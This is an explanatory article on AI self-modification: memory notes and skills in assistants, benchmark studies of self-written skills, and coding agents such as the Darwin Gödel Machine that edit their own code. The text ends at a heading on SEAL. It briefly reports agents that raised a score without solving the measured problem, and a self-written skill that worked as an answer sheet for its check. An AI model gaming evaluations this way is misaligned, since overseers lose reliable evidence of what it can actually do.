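# Can AI systems change how they work without being reprogrammed? The evidence from language models

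## What would count as a language model changing itself

In artificial intelligence, self-modification means that a system changes its own instructions, internal numbers or design. Mathematicians discussed the idea in the first years of electronic computing, and large language models have renewed interest in it. These models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting one small piece after another. Developers now run many of them as agents, which receive a goal and some tools and work through a long task with little supervision. An agent with file access can open the files that hold its own instructions, and researchers have begun to give some models access to their internal numbers.

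The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines machine learning as the development of models that "learn from data without being explicitly programmed". By that definition, engineers program a language model's training procedure but not the abilities that result from it. Every new version that a company releases therefore gets its abilities without explicit programming, yet few people would say that the model had changed itself. "Without being reprogrammed" needs a narrower meaning, and defining it requires some knowledge of what a language model contains.

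### Inside a language model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the lists with one another and with fixed numbers called weights, or parameters, to produce a new list for each token. The final layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. This calculation is called a forward pass. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, 96 layers and a hidden state of 12,288 numbers for each token at each layer.

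Training sets the weights. The training software runs the model on a passage, measures how far its prediction was from the token that really came next, and works out for every weight which way a small nudge would reduce the error. This quantity is the gradient, and the rule for a single weight *w* is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the error and *η* a small step size. Developers repeat the step over billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

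Using the finished model involves only forward passes, which produce an answer without changing any weights. *TFGN* (2026), a preprint on continual training, describes every leading language model now in use as frozen in this way. Companies update their models centrally every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). The models do not update after each conversation.

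One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model could do before. *TFGN* describes a model that put Chinese characters into English prose just after training on Chinese text, and one that put code into answers about mathematics just after training on JavaScript. An older remedy scores how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and protects the important ones. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) calls this infeasible for models with billions of weights, and still lists forgetting as the central obstacle.

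*In-Cell Learning* (2026), another preprint, argues that the main drawback of changing a model's weights is the loss of its test record, rather than forgetting. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside sign-offs all apply to one particular set of weights, so an operator who changes the weights can no longer rely on any of them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that a model that was safe at release could become unsafe as it learns, through malicious users or accidental loss of its safety training. A cure for forgetting would therefore make continuous updating possible, but would leave the operator running a model that nobody had tested.

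### Four things that can change

A product contains more than a model. Bengio and colleagues use the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system: several models together with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. For the model alone, a short formula is enough:

*y* = *f*(*θ*, *c*)

A language model's answer *y* depends on the input *c*, the weights *θ*, and the design *f*, which determines how the input and weights combine. A change can occur in any of these three or in the surrounding software.

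- Context (*c*) is the text or other input that the model has in front of it while it produces an answer: the user's message, the conversation so far, any documents.
- The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It includes standing instructions, tools, memory files and the control code that decides what enters the context and what happens to the answer.
- Weights (*θ*) are the numbers that training set.
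- Architecture (*f*) is the design of the network: its layers, their sizes and connections, and the kinds of input it accepts.

The scaffold and the context overlap in practice. A note in a memory file is part of the scaffold while it is stored on disk, and becomes part of the context whenever the software loads it.

A change of context can look much like learning. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and had it use each one in a sentence. They wrote the first example themselves, about a furry animal called a "whatpu". Another definition said that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The grammar is awkward, as the researchers admit, but the model had formed a plausible past tense for a verb defined one line earlier. Its weights had not changed, so without the definition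 in its context, the model has no record of "screeg".

In-context learning changes a model's behaviour through the instructions and examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. In 2020 Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into its context window of 2,048 tokens. *TFGN* puts current windows at 2 to 10 million tokens. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task this way or recognises one from its training.

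*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for the standard building block of these networks, running it with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly different weights in one part of the block. A changed context and a small change of weights can therefore produce the same answer, but in-context learning leaves the stored weights unchanged.

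Fine-tuning does change the file of weights. It continues the gradient training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples according to Brown and colleagues. A hospital group might fine-tune a general model on radiology images. The fine-tuned model needs no examples in its prompt, and the change lasts until someone trains the model again or restores the old weights.

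### Who specifies the change

An engineer who rewrites a line in a chatbot's instructions has specified the change itself. If she instead gives an agent write access to those instructions, a hundred practice tasks and an order to keep whatever raises the score, she has specified a goal, some tools and a test, and the agent writes the new line. This arrangement fits the phrase "without explicit reprogramming" because no person wrote or chose the change. The engineer still decided a good deal, including which files the agent may edit and what counts as a better score.

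The absence of a human author is not enough by itself. A faulty memory chip can alter a weight that nobody meant to alter, and what comes out is a damaged model. So it helps to ask five things about any case:

1. What changed: context, scaffold, weights or architecture?
2. Who proposed the change?
3. Who or what applied it?
4. Who decided to keep it?
5. Did it last?

Three familiar cases come out as follows.

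| | What changed | Who proposed it | Who or what applied it | Who decided to keep it | Did it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat turns on the heating | The heater's state; the rule and the set temperature stay the same | Nobody; the rule came from the factory | The switch | Nobody | Until the room is warm |
| A user tells a chatbot to answer in French | Context | The user | The scaffold, which puts the message in front of the model | The user, by carrying on | Until the conversation ends |
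| A company retrains its model | Weights | The company's engineers | Training software | The company, after tests | Until the next version |

A system changes itself, in more than a loose sense, only if the change originates with the system. The claim is stronger if the system also makes the change and evaluates whether to keep it. A thermostat responds to its surroundings but works exactly as it did when it left the factory. A chatbot can behave differently for a while at a person's request. Retraining changes a model more deeply and for longer, and the training algorithm sets the individual weights. But engineers choose the data and the measure of error, so the change doesn't originate with the model.

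### From Turing's remark to tests

Alan Turing raised the possibility of a machine changing how it works in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer not yet built. Programs, then called "instruction tables", could already alter themselves in a small way. A program could calculate a number and add it to one of its own stored instructions, changing which instructions it followed next. Turing imagined tables that modified themselves over a long period until nobody would recognise them, while the machine still did useful work, perhaps more efficiently than at first. He compared the machine to a pupil who learns much from a master and adds much more by his own work, and said he would feel obliged to call it intelligent.

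Turing said that people want a machine that can learn from experience, and that letting it alter its own instructions makes this possible, "but this of course does not get us very far". Later writers tend to leave out this caveat. The preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) opens its introduction with Turing's sentence but stops just before the caveat. Turing did not explain why he added it, but the most likely reason is that a machine that can overwrite an instruction still needs a way to work out what to write in its place. He thought a machine would need contact with human beings to adapt to their standards, and suggested chess, where the opponent's moves provide some of that contact.

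More than fifty years later the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out a strict rule for choosing what to write. His machine is a theoretical design. It starts with a program in two parts, one that deals with the outside world and one that searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms, statements that the proof search may take as true. They describe the hardware, the initial program itself, the rewards and costs that the machine can incur, and whatever is known about the environment. From these comes a measure of utility at time *t*:

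*u*(*t*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step, *T* is the end of the machine's life, and E marks an expected value.

The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof about it. It looks for a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds a valid one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The utility of leaving the program as it is accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources. On the five questions, the machine proposes, applies and approves every change, but a person wrote the axioms, which include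 the definition of "better".

The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. It can never prove some improvements useful because, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed, every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Other improvements have proofs too long for the time and memory available.

Almost every useful change to a language model falls into this forbidden group. Anyone can find out what an edited model outputs for one prompt by running it. But a proof that the edit is an improvement needs axioms that state which prompts people will send and which answers are good, and nobody has such axioms for open-ended conversation. The number of possible inputs is also an obstacle. With about 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 2,048, GPT-3 accepts more than 10^9,000 different inputs, and an edit to one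 weight can affect the output for any of them. A programmer can often reason about one labelled part of an ordinary program without considering the rest, but a model's weights have no labels, and Bengio and colleagues describe the inner workings of current models as poorly understood.

Testing is the alternative, and it gives weaker assurance. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, has a small example that can be restated as two rules for whole numbers in binary. Rule A outputs 1 if the last two digits differ and 0 if they match. Rule B outputs the third digit from the right. Both rules give 0, 1 and 1 on the numbers 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110), so a system that had learned the wrong rule would pass all three tests. The rules differ on the number 1 (001), where rule A gives 1 and rule B gives 0.

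Lu also proves that no general procedure can supply, for arbitrary programs, the extra information needed to turn a finite set of tests into a guarantee for every input. The theorem does not strictly rule out a proof for a language model, because its context window is finite and its inputs could in principle be listed, but the list is too long for this to work in practice.

Later systems therefore run the changed version and look at its score. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests edits to its own code, whereas his design requires a proof. Fan and colleagues compare the edited and unedited models on the same problems. Such a comparison is weak evidence if the problems also guided the edit, because the gain may not extend to other problems. The more convincing studies use held-out problems, which played no part in making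 the change.

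## Assistants that save notes and instructions for themselves

The simplest way for an assistant to change its future behaviour is to write a note that its scaffold loads into a later conversation. Several widely used products work this way.

### From a note to a change in behaviour

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, starts every session with an empty context. Anthropic's documentation describes two sets of files that carry information between sessions. People usually write the CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions such as the command that runs a project's tests. The model writes the other set, called auto memory, which records the user's preferences and corrections, the state of ongoing work, and where to find information outside the project. These notes leave out anything the model could work out from the code.

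Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to run her project's tests, and they fail because Redis, a database program, isn't running. She tells Claude Code that the tests need Redis.

1. The model writes a short note containing the fact, and a one-line entry for an index file, MEMORY.md.
2. Claude Code, which is ordinary software, saves both in a folder on her computer.
3. When she starts her next session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md into the context, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less. The model opens the longer note if the task calls for it.
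4. She asks for the tests again, and this time the model starts Redis first.

The weights are the same in both sessions. If she deletes the note and its index entry, the next session begins without the fact, and the tests will probably fail again.

The five questions have these answers:

1. *What changed?* Two files in the scaffold, and through them the context of later sessions.
2. *Who proposed it?* The model, using a fact that the programmer supplied. If she had said "remember this", the proposal would have been hers.
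3. *Who or what applied it?* Claude Code, which saved the files and loaded them.
4. *Who decided to keep it?* The model, on an estimate of whether the fact would be useful later. The programmer can read, edit or delete the note at any time, but the software doesn't need her approval to save it.
5. *Did it last?* Yes, until she or the model edits or deletes the file. The change applies only to that project on that computer.

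ChatGPT's memory has moved from notes that users request towards notes that the system writes unasked. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, the 2024 version saved memories only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and picks out what to keep. The 2026 version also revises old entries unasked as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

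A third kind of file, the skill, describes a procedure for one type of task. It comes in a folder, sometimes with scripts or templates. Claude Code loads a skill only when the user calls for it or the model judges it relevant, so a large collection takes up little context until the agent needs it. Agents can also write skills. For example, an agent that has worked out how to produce a company's monthly report can save the procedure for next month.

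### How conversations reach the weights

None of these files alters the model's weights, and the makers say that using their models does not change them. ChatGPT answers with the weights it learned in training, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. Microsoft, which hosts language models for business customers, calls them "stateless", meaning that they do not store prompts or answers.

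Conversations can still affect the weights of a later model. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic also trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic collects the conversations, removes some of the personal information, trains a model and evaluates it. Users get the new weights only when the company releases that model. The programmer's remark about Redis could end up in such a training set, but she cannot make the next model learn it.

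### Whether self-written skills help

A saved note changes an assistant's behaviour but may not improve it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills improve performance on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering, each with an automatic pass/fail check. Contributors drew the skills from public collections or their own experience, and reviewers rejected any that gave away a task's answer. Every agent attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, in a fresh environment each time. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. The model and task were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the skill files.

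The researchers then had three of the agents write their own skills. One session received the task and an instruction to write skills for it without solving it. A second session, which could not see the first one's reasoning, attempted the task with only those skills. Pass rates, in per cent, were:

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
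| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. A few runs with self-written skills have no result, but the largest number missing, 8 of 261, could account for only about 3 percentage points.

To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small set of runs, chosen because the conditions differed sharply. In 10 of the 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened the self-written skills. This explains why the skills didn't help, but not why the score fell by 11 points, since an unread file should leave the score roughly unchanged. Part of the loss may therefore come from differences in how the researchers carried out the runs, or from tasks outside the small sample.

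The Claude Code runs had a different problem. Both sessions shared one environment and one run, so writing the skill could use up the time for the task. On one task, the first session had already produced a correct answer, but the run ended before the skill was finished.

Skills that an agent did use could mislead it. One task asked for the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The agent had written in its skill that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and had included a script to convert them. In both attempts, it ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The test's designers later changed the check to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task was more ambiguous than it first appeared. But the agent had still treated a guess as fact because it was in the file.

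The clearest success for a self-written skill came from an agent that had examined the project it was about to repair. The skill listed the faulty components and every item the check would inspect, so it worked as an answer sheet for that project and would be of little use on another.

The size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports an earlier round of the same benchmark, which tested seven combinations of agent and model. In that round, agents with self-written skills scored on average only 1.3 points lower than agents with no skills. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks changed between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which used the 87-task version, reports that only 79 of those tasks were also in an 86-task version from earlier in the year. Self-written skills showed no benefit in either round.

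The *SkillsBench* agents also wrote their skills before attempting the task, and were told not to solve it while writing. An agent that writes a skill after finishing a task has more information, because it knows which steps failed and what finally worked. The experiment therefore tests how well a model can write advice in advance, and provides little evidence about whether it can learn from experience. A fair test of that would have an agent write a skill after one task and use it on a different task of the same kind. SkillLearnBench, a newer benchmark used in *Evolve Where It Matters*, would allow this test because it groups its tasks into families with several instances each.

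Even good skills become harder to use as a collection grows. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), researchers ran 84 of the *SkillsBench* tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. They first told the agent to load the right skills, then let it choose which to load, and then mixed in irrelevant skills. Pass rates fell substantially across these settings, although the right skills were present in all of them. In the hardest settings, the agent had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. Li and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that finding the right skill is usually not the main difficulty, but they gave each task only the few skills that belonged to it. An agent that saved a skill after every job would soon have a large collection to search, so its situation would be more like the hardest settings in the 2026 study.

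Evidence on chat memory is thinner and comes from the makers. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports how OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 systems scored on three internal OpenAI tests. Recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. The tests measure whether ChatGPT uses what it has stored, not whether people get better answers overall.

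### Notes that go wrong

An assistant can keep using a note after it stops being true. OpenAI gives the example of a user who once asked for a dinner recommendation in Singapore. Long after the trip, the user asks for takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT lists places in Singapore. In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, the company also admits that older memories could contradict one another. Its 2026 system is meant to reduce such errors, but by OpenAI's own measure it still fails about a quarter of the tests in which the passage of time matters.

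Removing a bad memory can take several steps. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from, so deleting a chat leaves its memories in place. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from the saved memories, the original chat and any connected file or app that contains it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less often without deleting it.

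Too many notes cause a different kind of failure, because everything the software loads takes up context. Claude Code loads MEMORY.md only up to its limit, and prompts the model to shorten the file when it grows too long. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, since the model follows longer files less reliably. If two instructions conflict, the model may follow either one.

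The *SkillsBench* results are consistent with this. Tasks that came with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained less than one point. But the researchers didn't vary the length of the skills for a given task, so tasks that need long instructions may just be harder to help with.

### Self-modification or record-keeping

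Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as a system changing itself. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that it does. They treat an agent as a model plus its scaffold, and define self-improvement as a change the agent makes to either part. A saved note that improves later work meets this definition. They describe changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights, which are more stable.

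The opposing view considers only the model. The programmer Simon Willison describes language models as stateless functions, to which the software passes the whole conversation each time. On this view, a memory feature is like a calendar program, where adding an appointment changes what the program shows but not how it works.

The calendar comparison fits the note about Redis better than it fits a skill. An appointment is a fact for the program to display, but a skill tells the agent how to do a job and may change how the agent does it. Text in a model's context can act as both data and instructions, much as Turing's machine could treat its own instructions as numbers. But a computer must execute its instructions, while a model may ignore a note. Anthropic describes its memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", and advises users to write a separate script for anything that must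 always happen.

According to OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*, the background a user has shared can carry over when a new model replaces an old one. The memory is therefore part of the product and can outlast the model that wrote it. It changes the assistant in a lasting way without changing the model. Both views of whether an AI system has changed are right, because the phrase can refer to either the assistant or the model.

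The case for self-modification is weakest on the fourth question, the decision to keep a change. The model predicts that a note will be useful, and the software saves it without comparing later work with and without it. When Li and colleagues made that comparison for skills, the self-written ones lowered the score. Some research agents that rewrite their own code run such a test before keeping an edit, which is a stronger form of self-modification than saving an untested note.

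## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests every new version of its own program on programming tasks, whereas nothing checks whether the notes an assistant saves are helpful.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) treat a coding agent as a frozen language model plus a repository, the folder of Python code that makes up its scaffold. Changing that code is a programming task, which the agent can already do, so the researchers could give the agent its own repository and ask it for an improvement.

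The researchers made the starting agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. It had one tool for running terminal commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. To fix one word in a long file with the editing tool, the model had to write out the entire file again.

### One cycle

The DGM keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only the starting agent. Each cycle tries to add one more.

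1. *Choose a parent.* The control software draws an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. *Read its failures.* OpenAI's model o1 receives the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including its attempted solution, the benchmark's hidden tests and their results.
3. *Propose a change.* o1 writes a description of one improvement, in the form that programmers use to report an issue on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Its instructions rule out fixes that would help with only one project.
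4. *Write the change.* The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives the description and edits its own repository to produce a new agent.
5. *Test the new agent.* It attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the more expensive of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
6. *Store it.* If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the software adds it to the archive with its score. Otherwise the software discards it.

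For the draw in the first step, each agent has a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the share of tasks the agent solved, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solved 20% gets about 0.05, so the software is about a tenth as likely to pick it. Once the first agent has nine working children, its weight also drops to 0.05, and the software becomes more likely to pick agents with fewer children.

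An agent can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The best agent on the more expensive benchmark has two such drops in its ancestry, at cycles 4 and 56. A search that accepted only improvements would have ended that line at cycle 4.

### Scores after 80 cycles

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one by changing the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages. The researchers also ran versions of the DGM with one part removed or altered. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

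| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Removing the archive lowered performance the most. Without it, the system could build only on the latest agent, so one bad edit hampered every later one, and the Polyglot score never rose above its starting point. Removing self-editing lowered scores by 10 or 11 points.

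The DGM's best SWE-bench agent performed about as well as OpenHands, which in April 2025 was the best human-designed agent that was open-source and independently checked. OpenHands solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same language model. The DGM started from a deliberately poor agent and roughly matched what skilled engineers had built. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Much of that probably went on testing, since testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Testing on 60 Polyglot tasks, with a cheaper model, cost about $5.

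These scores come from tasks that also guided the search, so they probably overstate the gain. On Polyglot, the best agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark (from 14.2% to 30.7%), which still includes those 50 tasks. On SWE-bench, all 200 tasks came from just three projects, Django, Sphinx and Astropy.

o1 also saw the hidden tests, so it could have passed answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this. In a separate experiment, though, some agents raised a score without solving the problem it was meant to measure.

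### What the agent changed

Several of the edits gave the agent better tools. One let it view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file. A later edit removed the command that overwrote files and added one that replaces an exact piece of text with another. If the text is missing or appears more than once, the command leaves the file unchanged and reports an error. The agent also wrote tests for the new command. Zhang and colleagues identify the agent with this feature as a turning point in the SWE-bench run, because many later improvements descended from it.

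Another edit made the agent discard any attempted solution that was empty or changed only test files, then try again, up to three attempts in all. This check suits SWE-bench, where solving a task always means changing the project's source code, but it would reject a correct answer if a programmer had asked only for new tests. A third kind of edit let the agent continue when a conversation became too long for the model's context window, by summarising the older part.

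Some of the edits also helped on other tasks and with other models, as generally useful edits should. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, although it had never trained on Polyglot. A version that practised only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as one that had practised on all of them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%.

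Other transfers were much weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. That agent had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, and when it was switched to either Claude model, it scored at most 1.3 points higher on Polyglot than the starting agent, a difference of about three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

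### What the agent could not change

The language models' weights stayed the same throughout, although the researchers mention agents that retrain their own models as a future possibility. The agent also could not change the benchmarks, the outer loop that chose parents and stored offspring, or the diagnosis step, in which o1 worked from instructions the researchers had written.

In terms of the five questions, the scaffold changed, o1 proposed each change, and the agent wrote it. A fixed rule determined what to keep based on the new agent's test results, and the changes lasted as files in the archive. A saved note is closer to self-modification in one respect, because the assistant's own model proposes it, while in the DGM a different company's model proposed the changes.

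### Successors

Four later systems each replaced one of the DGM's parts. Only Hyperagents gave the agent control of a part that it previously could not edit between tasks. Live-SWE-agent let an agent add tools during a task. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine, people improved parts that the agents still cannot edit.

The DGM could get better at improving itself because its benchmarks and its self-editing both required programming skill. An agent that practised writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code this way. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the DGM paper, therefore puts the diagnosis step inside the editable program. A hyperagent has one part that solves tasks and another that chooses and makes changes. The second part can rewrite both itself and the first.

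This brought no gain on programming. Hyperagents scored 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, against 30.7% for the DGM, though they started from a lower score. The benefit came in other fields. In one task, predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper, hyperagents were right for 71% of the test papers. The original DGM, whose fixed instructions were about programming, scored zero, and a DGM whose instructions the researchers had rewritten for the task scored 59%. In a second task, writing the reward formulas that train a simulated robot, hyperagents scored 0.372 and the rewritten DGM 0.348. Neither difference from the rewritten DGM was statistically significant. Hyperagents did about as well as a system that people had adapted by hand, without needing that adaptation.

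The zeros need careful interpretation. The starting agent also scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the progress was learning the right one.

In one experiment, the researchers moved an evolved hyperagent to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze its editing part and let it produce new task-solving agents for 50 cycles. The best of these agents scored 63%, while in a typical run the unevolved editing part produced none that scored above zero. Moving only the evolved editing part gave 62%, and moving only the task-solving part gave 10%. The useful part that carried over was therefore a better way of making edits, which included a log of every version's scores and a file of notes. According to one note, version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, version 64 was better balanced, and the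 next version should combine them.

In a longer test, with 200 cycles and every part free to change, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61% and those that started with the transferred agent reached 64%. That difference could be due to chance. The evolved editing part clearly gave a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that it led to a better final result.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, changes how the search chooses a parent. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, it judges an agent by the results of its family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 5 tasks out of 10, and its two children solved 2 and 3. Agent B solved 4, but its children solved 7 and 8. The DGM's formula makes A almost twice as likely as B to become a parent again. The Huxley rule adds up each family's results, 10 out of 30 for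 A's and 19 out of 30 for B's, and draws the next parent from probability distributions built on those totals. It usually picks B, because B's edits have led to better agents. The rule also spreads testing out, one task at a time, so that weak agents use less of the budget.

On a shared set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% and the DGM 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine took less than half the time, 512 hours against 1,231. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes these figures from earlier work. The hours are probably a total across jobs that ran in parallel, since the DGM's creators reported that a run took about two weeks.

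**Live-SWE-agent.** A DGM agent changes between tasks, but its tools stay fixed while it works on one. Xia and colleagues removed that restriction, along with DGM's search over agent versions. Their agent starts with only a terminal. After each step, a short message prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help, and if so the model writes a script and uses it. On one task, the agent had to fix a library catalogue program that read its records from MARC files, which people can't easily read, so it wrote a small program to display them. The need for that tool would have been hard to see before starting the task.

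On the full 500-task SWE-bench set, the agent scored 3 to 5 points higher with each of four language models when it wrote its own tools. The best result was 77.4%, compared with 74.2% for the plain agent using the same model. This required no search beforehand. But each task starts again from the plain agent, so the agent doesn't keep its tools from one task to the next. Xia and colleagues left the agent's control loop unchanged, although they argue that the approach could apply to every part of a scaffold.

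The Mendel Gödel Machine, by Liu and colleagues, changes the information an agent gets before it edits itself. In the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, each edit responds to the record of a single failure. The Mendel version can also compare an agent's records on two tasks, or compare its record on one task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive.

An agent can narrow down the cause of a failure by comparing it with another failure. Suppose a task needs four abilities: finding the right file, editing it, running the tests and keeping track of a long conversation. If the agent fails, any of the four could be the cause. If it also fails a second task that needs only two of those abilities, plus some that the first task didn't need, the two shared abilities become the most likely causes. If one of them is the real fault, the chance of picking it at random rises from one in four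 to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming the comparison is sound. If the two failures had unrelated causes, the comparison would mislead the agent.

This method raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The preprint reports that the method also beat its predecessors, but the 42.5-point gain is measured from the starting agent, so it includes whatever the older methods would have achieved. The same scaffold solved 96.9% with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The preprint appeared in August 2026, so others have had little time to check it.

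### Program search or self-modification

A sceptic could call all of this program search, in which software generates many programs, tests them and keeps the good ones. On this view, the language model generates the candidates, and the coding agent is just the kind of program the researchers chose to search for. The DGM's results partly support this view. When the starting agent wrote every edit, so that no agent edited itself, the system still made about three-fifths of the full system's gain on both benchmarks.

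Unlike ordinary program search, which leaves the searching program unchanged, the DGM uses the edited program to make the next edit. Once an agent had a command for replacing exact pieces of text, its descendants could use that command to rewrite themselves. The remaining two-fifths of the gain, 10 or 11 points, is the measured benefit of self-editing. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gap of 10 points there is probably real. The comparison on SWE-bench is less certain because the full system also cost about twice as much to run as the version without self-editing.

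The share of new agents that could still edit code followed a similar pattern. It was 51.3% in the full DGM, but 32.5% both when the starting agent wrote every edit and when agents edited themselves without an archive. Self-editing helped only with an archive, which let the search return to an earlier agent after a bad edit.

*Hyperagents* offers better evidence for the reply. An evolved editing part did well on a task that was new to it, while the original one failed, so the ability to improve had itself improved. Zhang and colleagues say plainly that their results do not establish that each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

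The DGM searches for better programs, and the program doing the searching is one of those it changes, so it is a real but limited case of self-modification. The idea is older than language models. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. According to the history in Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The DGM replaced that person with a benchmark, so it could run for 80 cycles without anyone judging the results. People still chose the benchmark, and the edits followed that choice closely, as the agent that throws away test-only work shows.

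## SEAL: a model that writes the data it is trained on

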